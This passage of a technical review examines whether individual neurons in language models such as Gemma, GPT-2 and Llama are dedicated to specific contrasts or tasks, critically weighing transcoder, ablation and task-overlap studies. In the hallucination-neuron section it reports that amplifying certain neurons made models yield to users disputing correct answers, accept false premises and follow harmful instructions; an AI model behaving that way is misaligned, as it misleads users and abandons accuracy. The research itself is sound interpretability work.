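In Gemma 3 4B, the share of neuron features rises from near zero in the earliest layers to more than 50% by the middle of the model. Neuron features are usually rarer in early layers, but the last two rows of the table show exceptions. The difference between early and late layers is larger in circuits. When the researchers kept only the ten most influential features per token in Gemma 3 27B, neuron features made up 11% of those in the first third of the layers and 77% of those in the last third. They suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful to a transcoder. A contrast that the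 model computes early may therefore correspond to neurons less closely than one it computes late.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired only about a third as often as the neuron it matched. A feature can be active in one kind of context while its neuron is also active in others, so a neuron feature is not evidence that its neuron is dedicated.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested how well each kind of unit can replace the original MLP. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction for the output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, although the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. Part of what a transcoder learns may therefore improve the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. Without the linear correction, however, keeping only the most active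 neurons made the predictions much worse.

### Would another training run find the same features?

If a dictionary feature reflects something in the model, a second dictionary trained on the same model should contain it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature that read and wrote similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.7.

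With dictionaries of about 260,000 features, roughly 89% of the neuron features recurred, compared with about 3% of the others. The number of recurring features grew slowly with dictionary size, reaching about 22,000 at a million features. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 counting each sign separately, so larger dictionaries did not find a large number of new stable features. However, only about half of the recurring features in the largest dictionary were neuron features.

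These were TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the most active features on each token. The result was quite different for JumpReLU transcoders, in which each feature has its own threshold. At a similar size, about 67,000 features recurred and only 13,000 of them were neuron features, so more than 80% of the stable features did not match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these unmatched features. The features weaken their claim that only neuron features correspond to something stable in the MLP, especially since most of the public transcoders they studied are JumpReLU transcoders.

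The starting weights also affect how closely a dictionary matches neurons. In TopK transcoders, many features that didn't match neurons had stayed close to their random starting directions. When the researchers started each feature at a neuron's direction, training reached the same loss faster, and the share of features whose reading direction had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Two dictionaries can therefore fit the same layer about equally well but lead to very different conclusions about how closely the layer's features match neurons.

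There is some evidence that neuron features describe the MLP's computation better than the other features do. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the derivatives of each transcoder's output with those of the original MLP. In the same layer, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for the remaining features. This test covers only small changes to the input, so it doesn't show what would happen if a researcher removed a feature.

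### Strong activations, weak activations and rare phrases

Neurons compare well with transcoder features only at their strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed Claude Haiku 4.5 ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked which unit a further excerpt belonged to. The model distinguished neurons less accurately than transcoder features when each unit's ten excerpts came from its whole range of activations.

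Suppose a neuron's strongest activations all occur on multi-step questions, while its weaker ones also occur on recipes and code. A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations would call it a reasoning neuron, but ablating it on every input would also remove the weaker activations, which may affect the output on recipes and code.

Transcoders have a clearer advantage on very specific features. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the compound-word probes from the Pythia study to 1,500 phrases such as "prime factors", again with negative samples that contained only one of the two words. They scored the probes by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive sample scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

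The probes on neurons reached a near-perfect mean AUC of 0.988. However, the researchers also took the best single neuron for each phrase in Gemma 3 4B and looked up the text that activated it most strongly in a large sample of web pages. That text contained the target phrase in essentially none of the 1,500 cases, compared with 75.6% of cases for the best single transcoder feature.

The two neuron results come from different kinds of probe. In the six layers tested, probes on one neuron had mean AUCs between 0.85 and 0.89, while probes on eight neurons had means between 0.98 and 0.99. The 0.988 figure falls in the range for eight neurons, whereas the search for the strongest activation used one. Several shared neurons can together identify a phrase that none of them identifies alone, as with "social security" in Pythia.

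A transcoder doesn't automatically solve this problem. In Qwen 3 4B, a standard TopK transcoder and one trained with a different objective had similar AUCs, but the strongest activation contained the target phrase in 2.6% and 21.7% of cases, respectively. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has a newer mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. Neurons in these MLPs matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases, more often than neurons in the other designs.

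### From a direction back to neurons

The direction for the word "red" is an example of one that combines shared neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and examined layer 22. Three neurons were active, and none was specific to the colour. One also responds to "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-sounding pieces of text such as "ted" and "teddy".

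One of their own transcoders had a feature whose strongest activations were only on "red". The researchers approximated the direction it writes as a combination of neuron directions:

0.49 × (red or transparent) + 0.40 × (colour words) + 0.21 × (red or ted) + 0.18 × (rid, rig or rip)

The combination makes sense because the first three neurons respond to "red" for different reasons and their other meanings don't overlap. But a different transcoder for the same layer contributed only neuron features to this prompt's circuit, including one that mixes "red" and "transparent" just as its neuron does. A researcher using that transcoder would not have found a separate unit for "red" in the circuit.

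Four neurons account for only part of even the cleaner feature. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the best single neuron and 0.78 with the combination of four. Squaring these values shows that the single neuron explains about 34% of the direction's squared length and the four together explain about 61%. The other 39% could come from many more neurons that the model uses to represent "red", or from the transcoder's random starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the example as preliminary and are unsure how far the model itself represents the features that transcoders find beyond its neurons.

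## Which narrow contrasts have been traced to a few neurons?

Recall and reasoning questions differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the neurons behind the contrast. Narrower contrasts are easier to control. In the smallest Pythia model, removing a single neuron made French text harder to predict but barely affected other languages. Researchers have also looked for small sets of neurons behind other contrasts, such as between two senses of a word or between correct and incorrect answers.

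### Two senses of one word

"Bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, looked for neurons that separate such senses, mainly in the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. They took 407 words from a collection of sentences with hand-labelled senses and, for each word, calculated Cohen's d between each neuron's activations on the two senses. They called a neuron *sense-selective* if d was above 2, and *sense-blind* if it was active but d was below 0.5. Fewer than 1% of the neurons in each layer were sense-selective.

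Some of these neurons may have passed by chance, because each sense had only 5 to 15 sentences. If the noise follows a bell curve, about 1.3% of irrelevant neurons would exceed a d of 2 with five sentences per sense, and about 0.03% would with ten.

The researchers then replaced the selected neurons' activations at the ambiguous word with their average values. On held-out sentences, the intact model favoured the right sense 73% of the time, as measured by the probabilities it gave to words such as "loan" and "river". Ablating the sense-selective neurons lowered accuracy by 8 points, while ablating sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than 1. If guessing gives 50%, ablating the sense-selective neurons removed only about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, so the rest came from other parts of the model.

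In another experiment, they ablated the neurons for each sense separately, using 53 words and 142 neurons per group. They measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well:

| Neurons removed | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
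| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Only the sense B half of this apparent double dissociation is convincing, because removing random neurons changed the perplexity on sense A by more than removing the neurons selected for it. In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing sense-selective neurons changed the output three to five times as much as removing the same number of sense-blind or random ones. The ratio fell to between 1.2 and 2.1 in models with 12 to 13 billion parameters.

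Many other neurons carry some information about the sense. A classifier that read random neurons identified it 69% of the time, compared with 91% for sense-selective neurons and 42% for sense-blind ones. A score below 50% suggests that the researchers chose the neurons using the same sentences they tested the classifier on. If a neuron has the same average for both senses, leaving out a sentence moves the average for that sentence's sense away from the sentence's own value, so the classifier tends to choose the other sense. Choosing neurons this way would probably also make the 91% too high. In a test on 20 other words, which compared neurons by relative selectivity, the gap was much smaller, with 89.8% for the most selective quarter and 83.6% for sense-blind neurons.

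These ablations compared two senses of the same word, so they don't show what the neurons do on other words. The word itself could also be identified from the sense-selective neurons about as well as from the other groups of neurons, so the sense-selective neurons carried information about more than its sense.

### Shared by two concepts, or dedicated to one word?

The paper's main warning is that a neuron that responds to both senses of "bank" may simply be responding to the word. Such a neuron seems to combine two unrelated concepts, lenders and rivers, and a standard measure would count it as evidence of superposition.

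To separate these explanations, Ait Hou and Hwa measured the similarity S of the model's neuron activations for four kinds of sentence pair. The two sentences could share the word, the meaning, both or neither. They then calculated

R = (S(same word only) − S(same meaning only)) / (S(both) − S(neither))

R is positive if sharing a word makes the activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. In Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only the word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only the meaning, and R was 0.45. R was positive in all nine models tested. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

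Much of this effect may come directly from the input. GPT-2's token vectors have an R of 0.71 before any layer processes them, and R exceeds that value only in the first layer. The correction for word identity reclassified only about 10% of the GPT-2 neurons that the standard measure had flagged as polysemantic, although the researchers consider this a conservative estimate.

The warning still matters for any comparison of two tasks. If the recall and reasoning questions both mention France, neurons for the word "France" will be active in both conditions. A researcher who measures the overlap might conclude that recall and reasoning share neurons, when the overlap comes only from the shared subject matter.

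Word identity also shows that a property can involve many neurons but few directions. The researchers could identify the word about 85% of the time from any of the groups of neurons they compared. Yet removing 20 directions from GPT-2's 3,072-dimensional activations lowered the average R from 0.65 to 0.41.

### Singular and plural

For grammatical number, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found a few important units, but these were SAE features, not neurons. For each of three models, they trained a dictionary on the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. They then gave a feature on a singular noun its value from the plural form, or the reverse, and measured how far the model's preference between singular and plural verbs moved:

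strength = (B(patched) − B(original)) / (B(other sentence) − B(original))

B summarises the preference over 367 pairs of verb forms. A strength of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the patched sentence has the same preference as the other sentence. These are the results for sentences such as "The man that the dog sees", counting features with a strength above 0.2 in at least one direction:

| Model | Features found | Strongest feature, plural to singular | Same feature, singular to plural |
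|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 8 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

The eight features in Pythia must carry overlapping parts of the contrast, because their strengths from plural to singular add up to 3.6. The researchers suspect that many of their features are redundant, partly because the directions are not at right angles.

Nearly all the features marked the plural. The model seems to use the singular by default when no plural feature is active. If a contrast works this way, one of its conditions has no units of its own, so a researcher can't produce a double dissociation by removing one set for each condition. But the dictionary may exaggerate the asymmetry, because its offset can absorb whatever is common to most tokens.

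The plural features were not dedicated to number either. In Pythia, one was strongest on people and organisations, another on physical objects, and a third on words related to art, religion and communication. The measure of strength penalised patches that changed the model's choice of verb as well as the verb's form, but the researchers did not test unrelated tasks.

They also found a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs when they activated it artificially after phrases such as "The man that the dog sees". The next verb has to agree with "man", but during normal processing the feature's activation followed the number of "dog". So an intervention can show that a unit can change an answer without showing that the model normally uses it that way. The closest evidence on grammatical number from neurons rather than features is the circuit of about 200 units that Arora and colleagues found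 in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Rare and common tokens

No later layer changes the effect that last-layer neurons have on the output. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) removed these neurons one at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models and measured how much worse each model predicted rare tokens in a sample of 25,088 tokens from web text. The neurons ranked highest by this measure formed a group with unusually large effects. Below them, the effects declined steadily and then became negligible. The ranking for common tokens had no such group.

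Training produces these specialized neurons gradually. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) divides them into those that raise the probability of rare tokens and those that lower it.

The specialists tended to be active together in structured ways, and their joint activity varied along fewer dimensions, but they did not form distinct groups. Because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, *Distributed Specialization* grouped neurons by their activity and measured *modularity*, which compares the connections inside groups with those expected by chance. The specialists scored 0.05 to 0.11 and the control neurons 0.04 to 0.09. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, also found no clusters in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and no attention heads that preferentially send information to the specialists.

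These neurons may also affect common tokens but rank lower there, which would explain why no top group appears for common tokens. A neuron that changes the model's overall confidence, without targeting any particular token, would also look like a specialist for rare tokens. Suppose one common token has a probability of 90% and 100 rare tokens have 0.1% each. If a neuron shrinks all their logits by 10%, the common token falls to 82% and each rare token rises to 0.18%. The loss rises by 0.09 when the common token is correct and falls by 0.59 when a rare one is, a change more than six times as large.

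### Answering from the prompt or from memory

Some neurons, called *entropy neurons*, adjust the model's confidence. They write to the residual stream in directions that barely change any token's score directly. But they make the stream's vector longer, so the final normalisation step shrinks the vector's other components and brings the scores closer together.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether these neurons also help determine whether a model answers from its prompt or its memory. Given a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", a model that copies the prompt answers "Italy", and one that relies on memory answers "France". In Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, they selected 12 neurons in the last layer, fewer than 2 in 1,000. They selected these neurons by their weights alone, so the prompts could not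 bias the selection.

They replaced the activations with averages and compared the effect with that of 100 random sets of the same size. The entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more often than about 99% of the random sets. But the changes were rare, and few of them were switches from memory to prompt:

| Change after ablation | Entropy neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| From memory to prompt | 0.4% | 0.2% |
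| From neither to prompt | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| From prompt to memory | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Each percentage is a share of the answers that originally came from the first source. The model kept 99.5% of its answers from memory, so these 12 neurons can't be the main reason it prefers memory. The effect is larger on prompts where the model originally gave a third answer, such as "Spain". Its preference may have been weak in those cases, and a small change in the scores would then be enough to put the copied word on top.

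Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying, and they found similar effects in several other models. The evidence is weaker in Mistral 7B and Pythia 1.4B, where the entropy neurons had a larger overall effect than about 91% and 92.5% of the random sets of neurons, respectively. The researchers leave the neurons' role in other language tasks to future work. Since these neurons regulate confidence in general, there is little reason to think they are dedicated to this contrast.

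### Incorrect and correct answers

Even fewer neurons seem to be enough to predict whether an answer is wrong. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, studied *hallucinations*, plausible but false answers, in six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For the tokens of the answer, they measured how large each neuron's contribution to the MLP output was:

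contribution of neuron i = |hᵢvᵢ| / |Vh|

Here vᵢ is column i of the down-projection V. They then trained a linear classifier with an *L1 penalty*, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and so drives most weights to zero. They kept the neurons whose activity predicted wrong answers, about nine in Llama 3.1 8B and about 160 in Mistral 7B.

On new trivia questions, these neurons predicted errors in Gemma 3 4B with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for the same number of random neurons. They usually generalised to other subjects. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about things that don't exist, where accuracy was 43.1%, compared with 50.6% for random neurons.

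Gao and colleagues also multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to a user who disputed a correct answer, and carry out harmful instructions. They interpret this as a single tendency to comply at the expense of accuracy. If this is right, the neurons are not dedicated to the contrast between true and false answers, though they may be dedicated to compliance. Alternatively, the neurons may serve several separate functions that the scaling changed together.

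In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Nine neurons in Gemma predicted errors on trivia questions with an AUC of 0.81, so the predictive signal replicated. But the selected neurons were largely interchangeable with others. Of 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier had left out. None appeared in all three selections, yet a classifier trained on one set predicted errors on the others better than chance.

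The L1 penalty explains how this can happen. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation. A classifier can give them the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) with the same predictions and the same penalty of 1. If their activations differ slightly, chance variation in the data can determine which neuron the classifier keeps. A penalty on the squared weights would instead be lower for equal weights, at 0.5 rather than 1. When Cavus and colleagues switched to a squared penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the highest-ranked ones. So nine selected neurons can stand for a much larger group.

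Their ablations also give little support for a causal role. Setting the nine neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, but removing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a drop only 1 point smaller. In the medical model, removing seven selected neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 points, while removing random neurons changed it more, raising it by 1.8 points. The researchers report that both effects of the selected neurons are statistically significant, but they compared the ablated model with the intact one, not with a model missing random neurons.

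It is also surprising that accuracy fell, since removing neurons that cause errors should raise it. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, including any whose activity predicted correct answers. They did not test other abilities after ablation, and they acknowledge that general damage to the model could explain the result.

### Why some contrasts look concentrated

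The clearest cases of a few neurons having a strong effect involve the last layers and the choice of the next token. In informal experiments with Gemma 2 2B, copying the activations of as few as five neurons in the last eight layers from one prompt to another sometimes changed the model's answer, for example about a state's capital. The experimenter had selected the neurons by their estimated effect on that answer, so some strong effects were to be expected. Refusal appears to depend on a more widely spread set of neurons.

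A contrast that the model can infer from many clues tends to look spread across more neurons. Several words in a sentence can reveal the sense of "bank", and many correlated neurons predict whether an answer is wrong. A short list of neurons may be due more to the method than to the model. An L1 penalty favours short lists, a threshold of d = 2 excludes weak neurons, and Tighidet and colleagues chose as few entropy neurons as possible. So their 12 neurons and the nine for wrong answers can't be compared as measures of how widely a model spreads each contrast.

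None of these studies tested its neurons on varied enough text to show that they were dedicated. The word-sense experiment tested the other sense of the same word, and the rare-token experiment compared rare tokens with common ones. Only Gao and colleagues tested clearly different behaviours, and those behaviours also changed when the neurons were changed.

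## Do different tasks use different neurons?

Some researchers list the most important neurons for each of several tasks and measure how much the lists overlap. A small overlap suggests that each task has its own neurons, but even randomly chosen lists would share some neurons.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

The usual measure is the *Jaccard index*, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose a model has N neurons and each list is a random fraction p of them. On average, p²N neurons are on both lists and 2pN − p²N are on at least one, so the expected overlap is about

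J = p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

If each list contains 40% of the neurons, the overlap expected by chance is 25%, but if each contains 0.1%, it is only 0.05%. An overlap of 10% is therefore far above chance for the short lists and well below it for the long ones.

Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) want to run language models on small devices by loading only the neurons a task needs. In *SelectInfer*, they recorded activations in Llama 3.2 3B on 100 prompts each for question answering, summarisation and translation, and listed the most active 40% of neurons in every layer for each task. They report that the lists for different tasks overlap by only 24% to 26%, and conclude that each task activates its own set of neurons. If they used the Jaccard index, random lists of the same size would also overlap by about 25%.

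However, they don't define "overlap", and they also report 68% to 72% for what appears to be the same selection, this time as evidence that some neurons are active on every task. What these figures mean depends on the measure:

| Possible meaning of "overlap" | Chance value | If the overlap is 24–26% | If the overlap is 68–72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons on both lists, divided by neurons on at least one (Jaccard) | 25% | At chance | Far above chance |
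| Neurons on both lists, divided by the length of one list | 40% | Below chance | Far above chance |
| Neurons on both lists, divided by all neurons in the layer | 16% | Above chance | Impossible, since the maximum is 40% |

The figures nearly agree if the higher one is a share of one list and the lower one is a share of the whole layer, because 68% to 72% of 40% is 27% to 29%. Both would then mean that the tasks mostly use the same active neurons.

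Kabakibo and colleagues also divided each task's prompts into ten groups of ten. The lists for different groups overlapped by 59% for question answering and 70% for summarisation. If they measured this the same way as the 68% to 72% overlap between tasks, the lists for two different tasks overlap about as much as the lists for two samples of one task. But lists based on ten prompts are noisier than lists based on 100, which lowers the overlap within a task.

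An overlap far above chance doesn't show that two tasks share a computation, because some neurons may be strongly active on any text. Suppose each task's list contains 40% of the neurons, made up of the same 30% for every task and another 10% chosen at random from the rest. The Jaccard index of two lists is then about 65%, even though neither list depends on the task.

The active neurons do affect the model's answers. When the researchers loaded 70% of the neurons in most layers, the model gave exact answers to 11.6% of the questions in one test set if they chose the neurons by activity, and 0.3% if they chose at random. But they don't report testing the model on one task with another task's neurons, which would show whether the neurons are specific to a task.

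### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues used much shorter lists and many more tasks. Eight tasks test language, such as subject-verb agreement, and 20 test formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and short Python programs. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The researchers chose these four domains because neuroscientists have linked each to a different network in the human brain, though they note that many of the individual tasks lack direct evidence from brain recordings.

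Attribution patching at the last token of the prompt gave a score to every neuron in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task's set of neurons was the 0.1% with the highest total scores over all of the task's examples. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks from the same domain and by 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. The overlap was higher within a domain in all six models.

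Both figures are far above the chance value of 0.05%. In Mistral Small, the smallest of the six models, each list contains 1,311 neurons. On average, a list shares about 260 neurons with the list for another task in its domain and about 80 with the list for a task in a different domain, while two random lists would share one or two. Even within a domain, about 80% of a task's top neurons do not appear on another task's list.

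The separation between domains weakens as the lists get longer:

| Share of neurons on each list | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

When each task's list contains 5% of the neurons, tasks from different domains overlap almost three quarters as much as tasks from the same domain. The overlap between domains is four times what chance would produce. The neurons that matter most to a task are fairly specific to its domain, but many less important ones also matter in other domains.

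To test the lists causally, Han and colleagues ablated one task's top 0.1% of neurons while the model performed another task. They gave each neuron the activation it had on the altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points if the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points if they did not. The effect varied widely between domains:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks outside it |
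|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The language neurons come closest to being dedicated to a domain, because ablating them barely affected the reasoning tasks. The evidence that social reasoning has dedicated neurons is weak. Averaged over the six models, ablating its neurons did not harm social tasks significantly more than other tasks (p = 0.074). Ablating neurons from the other domains lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half as much as ablating neurons from other social tasks did.

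The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 comparisons within domains. Many of its tasks are close variants of one another. Eight of them differ only in whether the model adds and subtracts or multiplies and divides, whether there are two numbers or three, and whether the problem uses digits or words. If each domain had equal weight, the average overlap within domains would fall from 12.9% to 11.4%, and the average loss from 25.9 to 19.1 points.

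The size of the losses also depends on the replacement value. In Qwen2.5 32B, replacing activations with those from the altered problem lowered accuracy by 32.9 points within formal reasoning and 14.9 within physical reasoning, while replacing them with their averages lowered it by 8.0 and 1.8. An activation from the altered problem pushes the model towards the wrong answer, while an average only removes the neuron's support for the right one. With averages, the losses were still larger within domains than between them, so the neurons were still specific, but the model could do most of each task without the neurons selected for a related one.

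Han and colleagues also illustrate the difference with one question about a rubber band left in a hot car. After they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, Qwen2.5 32B made grammatical mistakes but still described the physics correctly. After they did the same with the neurons for physical reasoning, the model wrote fluently but drew the wrong conclusions.

### Do the lists reflect reasoning or vocabulary?

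Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, such as words for materials in the physical tasks and words for feelings in the social ones. This shared vocabulary could explain much of the overlap.

Han and colleagues therefore measured how similar the prompts were in four ways, from shared vocabulary to similarity in meaning. They grouped the tasks by each measure and scored how well the groups matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while the best text measure, based on sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise the meaning of a sentence), scored 0.39.

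They also fitted a regression that predicted neuron overlap from text similarity and whether two tasks belonged to the same domain. Sharing a domain remained a significant predictor with every text measure, but its coefficient was only 0.14 with sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three measures. Similarity in the prompts' meaning may therefore explain much of the apparent effect of domain, but not all of it.

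As another control, the researchers repeated the analysis on the smallest GPT-2 model, which does well on the language tasks but fails at the reasoning tasks. It answered both versions of a reasoning problem correctly only 3% to 9% of the time, depending on the domain, compared with 25% for guessing. It usually gave the same answer to both. Its neuron lists separated language from reasoning but barely separated the three kinds of reasoning. The researchers argue that GPT-2 can represent the meanings of the words, so meaning alone can't explain the separation in the larger models.

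But GPT-2 is a poor match for those models. It has only 36,864 neurons, so a list of 0.1% of them contains 37. When a model barely responds to the change between two prompts, its attribution scores may also be mostly noise. A large model from early in training, which has learned the words but can't yet solve the problems, would be a better comparison.

The text measures compare the prompts but not the answers. The researchers scored neurons at the last token, just before the model produces its answer, and tasks in one domain often have similar answers. Arithmetic answers are numbers, for example, and the answers to several social tasks are emotions. A neuron that promotes numbers in general could appear on every arithmetic list, even if the model used different neurons for the calculations. Similar answers can't explain all the overlap, because arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words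 share neurons although their answers look different. Using yes-or-no questions in all four domains would show more clearly whether tasks share neurons because their answers are similar or because the model solves them in similar ways.

### Specific neurons that seldom recur

A list of neurons for a whole task can hide differences between the task's examples. Li and Subramani examined these differences in five models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, logical expressions, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, easy science questions, hard science questions, and indirect object identification, the two-name task that Gong and colleagues studied.

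For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the most important 10% of units. They then defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as units and once with single neurons, using both EAP-IG and RelP to score them:

| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
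| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (average) | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The same heads and blocks matter across examples, but they are hardly specific to a task. Neurons are task-specific, though few of those that matter on one example also matter on most others. Even 3.9% is above chance, because if 10% of neurons were chosen at random for each example, the same neuron would almost never be chosen in half of 1,000 examples.

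The size of the units can produce this trade-off. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. Suppose each addition problem needs ten of them, but a different ten each time. The block is then important for every addition problem, even though no neuron is needed twice. If science questions need other neurons in the same block, both tasks depend on the block without sharing any neurons.

In some models, the circuits have to overlap because there are so few blocks to choose from. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, each EAP-IG circuit has 22 to 24 units, nearly all of them MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 blocks. Two random selections of 23 blocks would share about 20, and the circuits for different tasks share 20 or 21 units on average. Removing so many blocks would probably ruin almost any task, so we can infer little from the low specificity about how the model organises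 its tasks.

Some large units seem to do similar work in different tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, three attention heads belonged to all six circuits. One of them directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the truth values in logical expressions, and 47% to the names in the two-name task. Such a head could fetch the relevant part of the prompt whatever the task.

The neuron circuits for different tasks overlap much less, but still more than expected by chance. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG found 851 neurons for addition. On average, 25 of these are also in another task's circuit, compared with about nine expected by chance. The overlap between the circuits for easy and hard science questions is far larger, at 35% to 56% depending on the model and method.

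Ablating those 851 neurons, fewer than 0.4% of the total, removed all of Gemma's accuracy on addition. On the colour and science questions, ablating a task's own neurons removed 55% to 72% of its accuracy. But ablating another task's neurons also removed 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks. So these neurons matter most to their own task but are not dedicated to it.

### When the recurring units are the wrong ones

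Indirect object identification was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged even though the task has many recurring neurons. In GPT-2 small, attention heads perform much of this task, and ablating a circuit made only of MLP neurons leaves those heads intact.

Experiments with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B suggest a further reason. Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that recurred across the two-name sentences, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead removed the most important 10% of features for each sentence, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 100,000 times less likely. They infer that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between sentences. If so, keeping only the units that recur removes the ones that produce the answer.

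The researchers also tested whether SAE features could be both specific and consistent. On the same six tasks, the specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Features recurred somewhat more often, averaging 17.3% compared with 9.4% for neurons. Most of this difference comes from addition, where recurrence was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Features from dictionaries four times as large did not recur more often on the three tasks where the researchers tried them.

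The result for addition fits the idea that a model can use the same direction on many problems while the important neurons change. But the SAEs take the residual stream as input, which also contains the output of attention heads, so the difference may come from where the measurements were made rather than from the type of unit.

The feature circuits were also about a tenth as large as the neuron circuits, but much of this difference comes from how the researchers selected them. They took 10% of the features with a nonzero score on an example, which gave roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features, but 10% of all neurons, or about 24,000.

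The choice of scoring method can change a circuit more than the choice of task does. For heads and blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 23%, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. With both methods, neurons were still more specific and less consistent than larger units, so that contrast is more secure than a claim that any particular neuron belongs to a task.

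### Adding up scores or counting examples

Han and colleagues find that related tasks share neurons, while Li and Subramani find that even different examples of the same task share few of them. These results are compatible because the studies choose their neurons differently.

Suppose neuron A scores 100 on 20 of a task's 1,000 examples and 0 on the rest, while neuron B scores 1 on every example. Han and colleagues would rank A higher because its scores add up to 2,000 and B's add up to 1,000. Li and Subramani would drop A because it matters on only 2% of the examples, but they would keep B if a score of 1 put it in the top 10% often enough. A list based on total scores can therefore stay much the same from one large sample to the next, even if most of its neurons matter on only a few examples.

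The studies also look at different parts of the prompt. Han and colleagues use only the last token, while Li and Subramani add up each neuron's scores over all tokens, so they include neurons that process particular names, numbers or objects, which change between examples. This may explain why neurons recurred more often on logical expressions and colour questions than on most other tasks, since both have simple templates and few possible answers. However, the study did not vary wording and answers separately.

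The choice of tasks also matters. Most of the 46 tasks have several close relatives in their domain. Among the six tasks, only the easy and hard science questions are that closely related, and their neurons overlap strongly. Addition and logical expressions would both count as formal reasoning, but their neurons overlap little. This is consistent with Han and colleagues' results, where most top neurons also differ between tasks within a domain. The models differ in size too, and Li and Subramani suggest that larger ones might have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific. Measuring recurrence on the 46 tasks in the larger models would test this.

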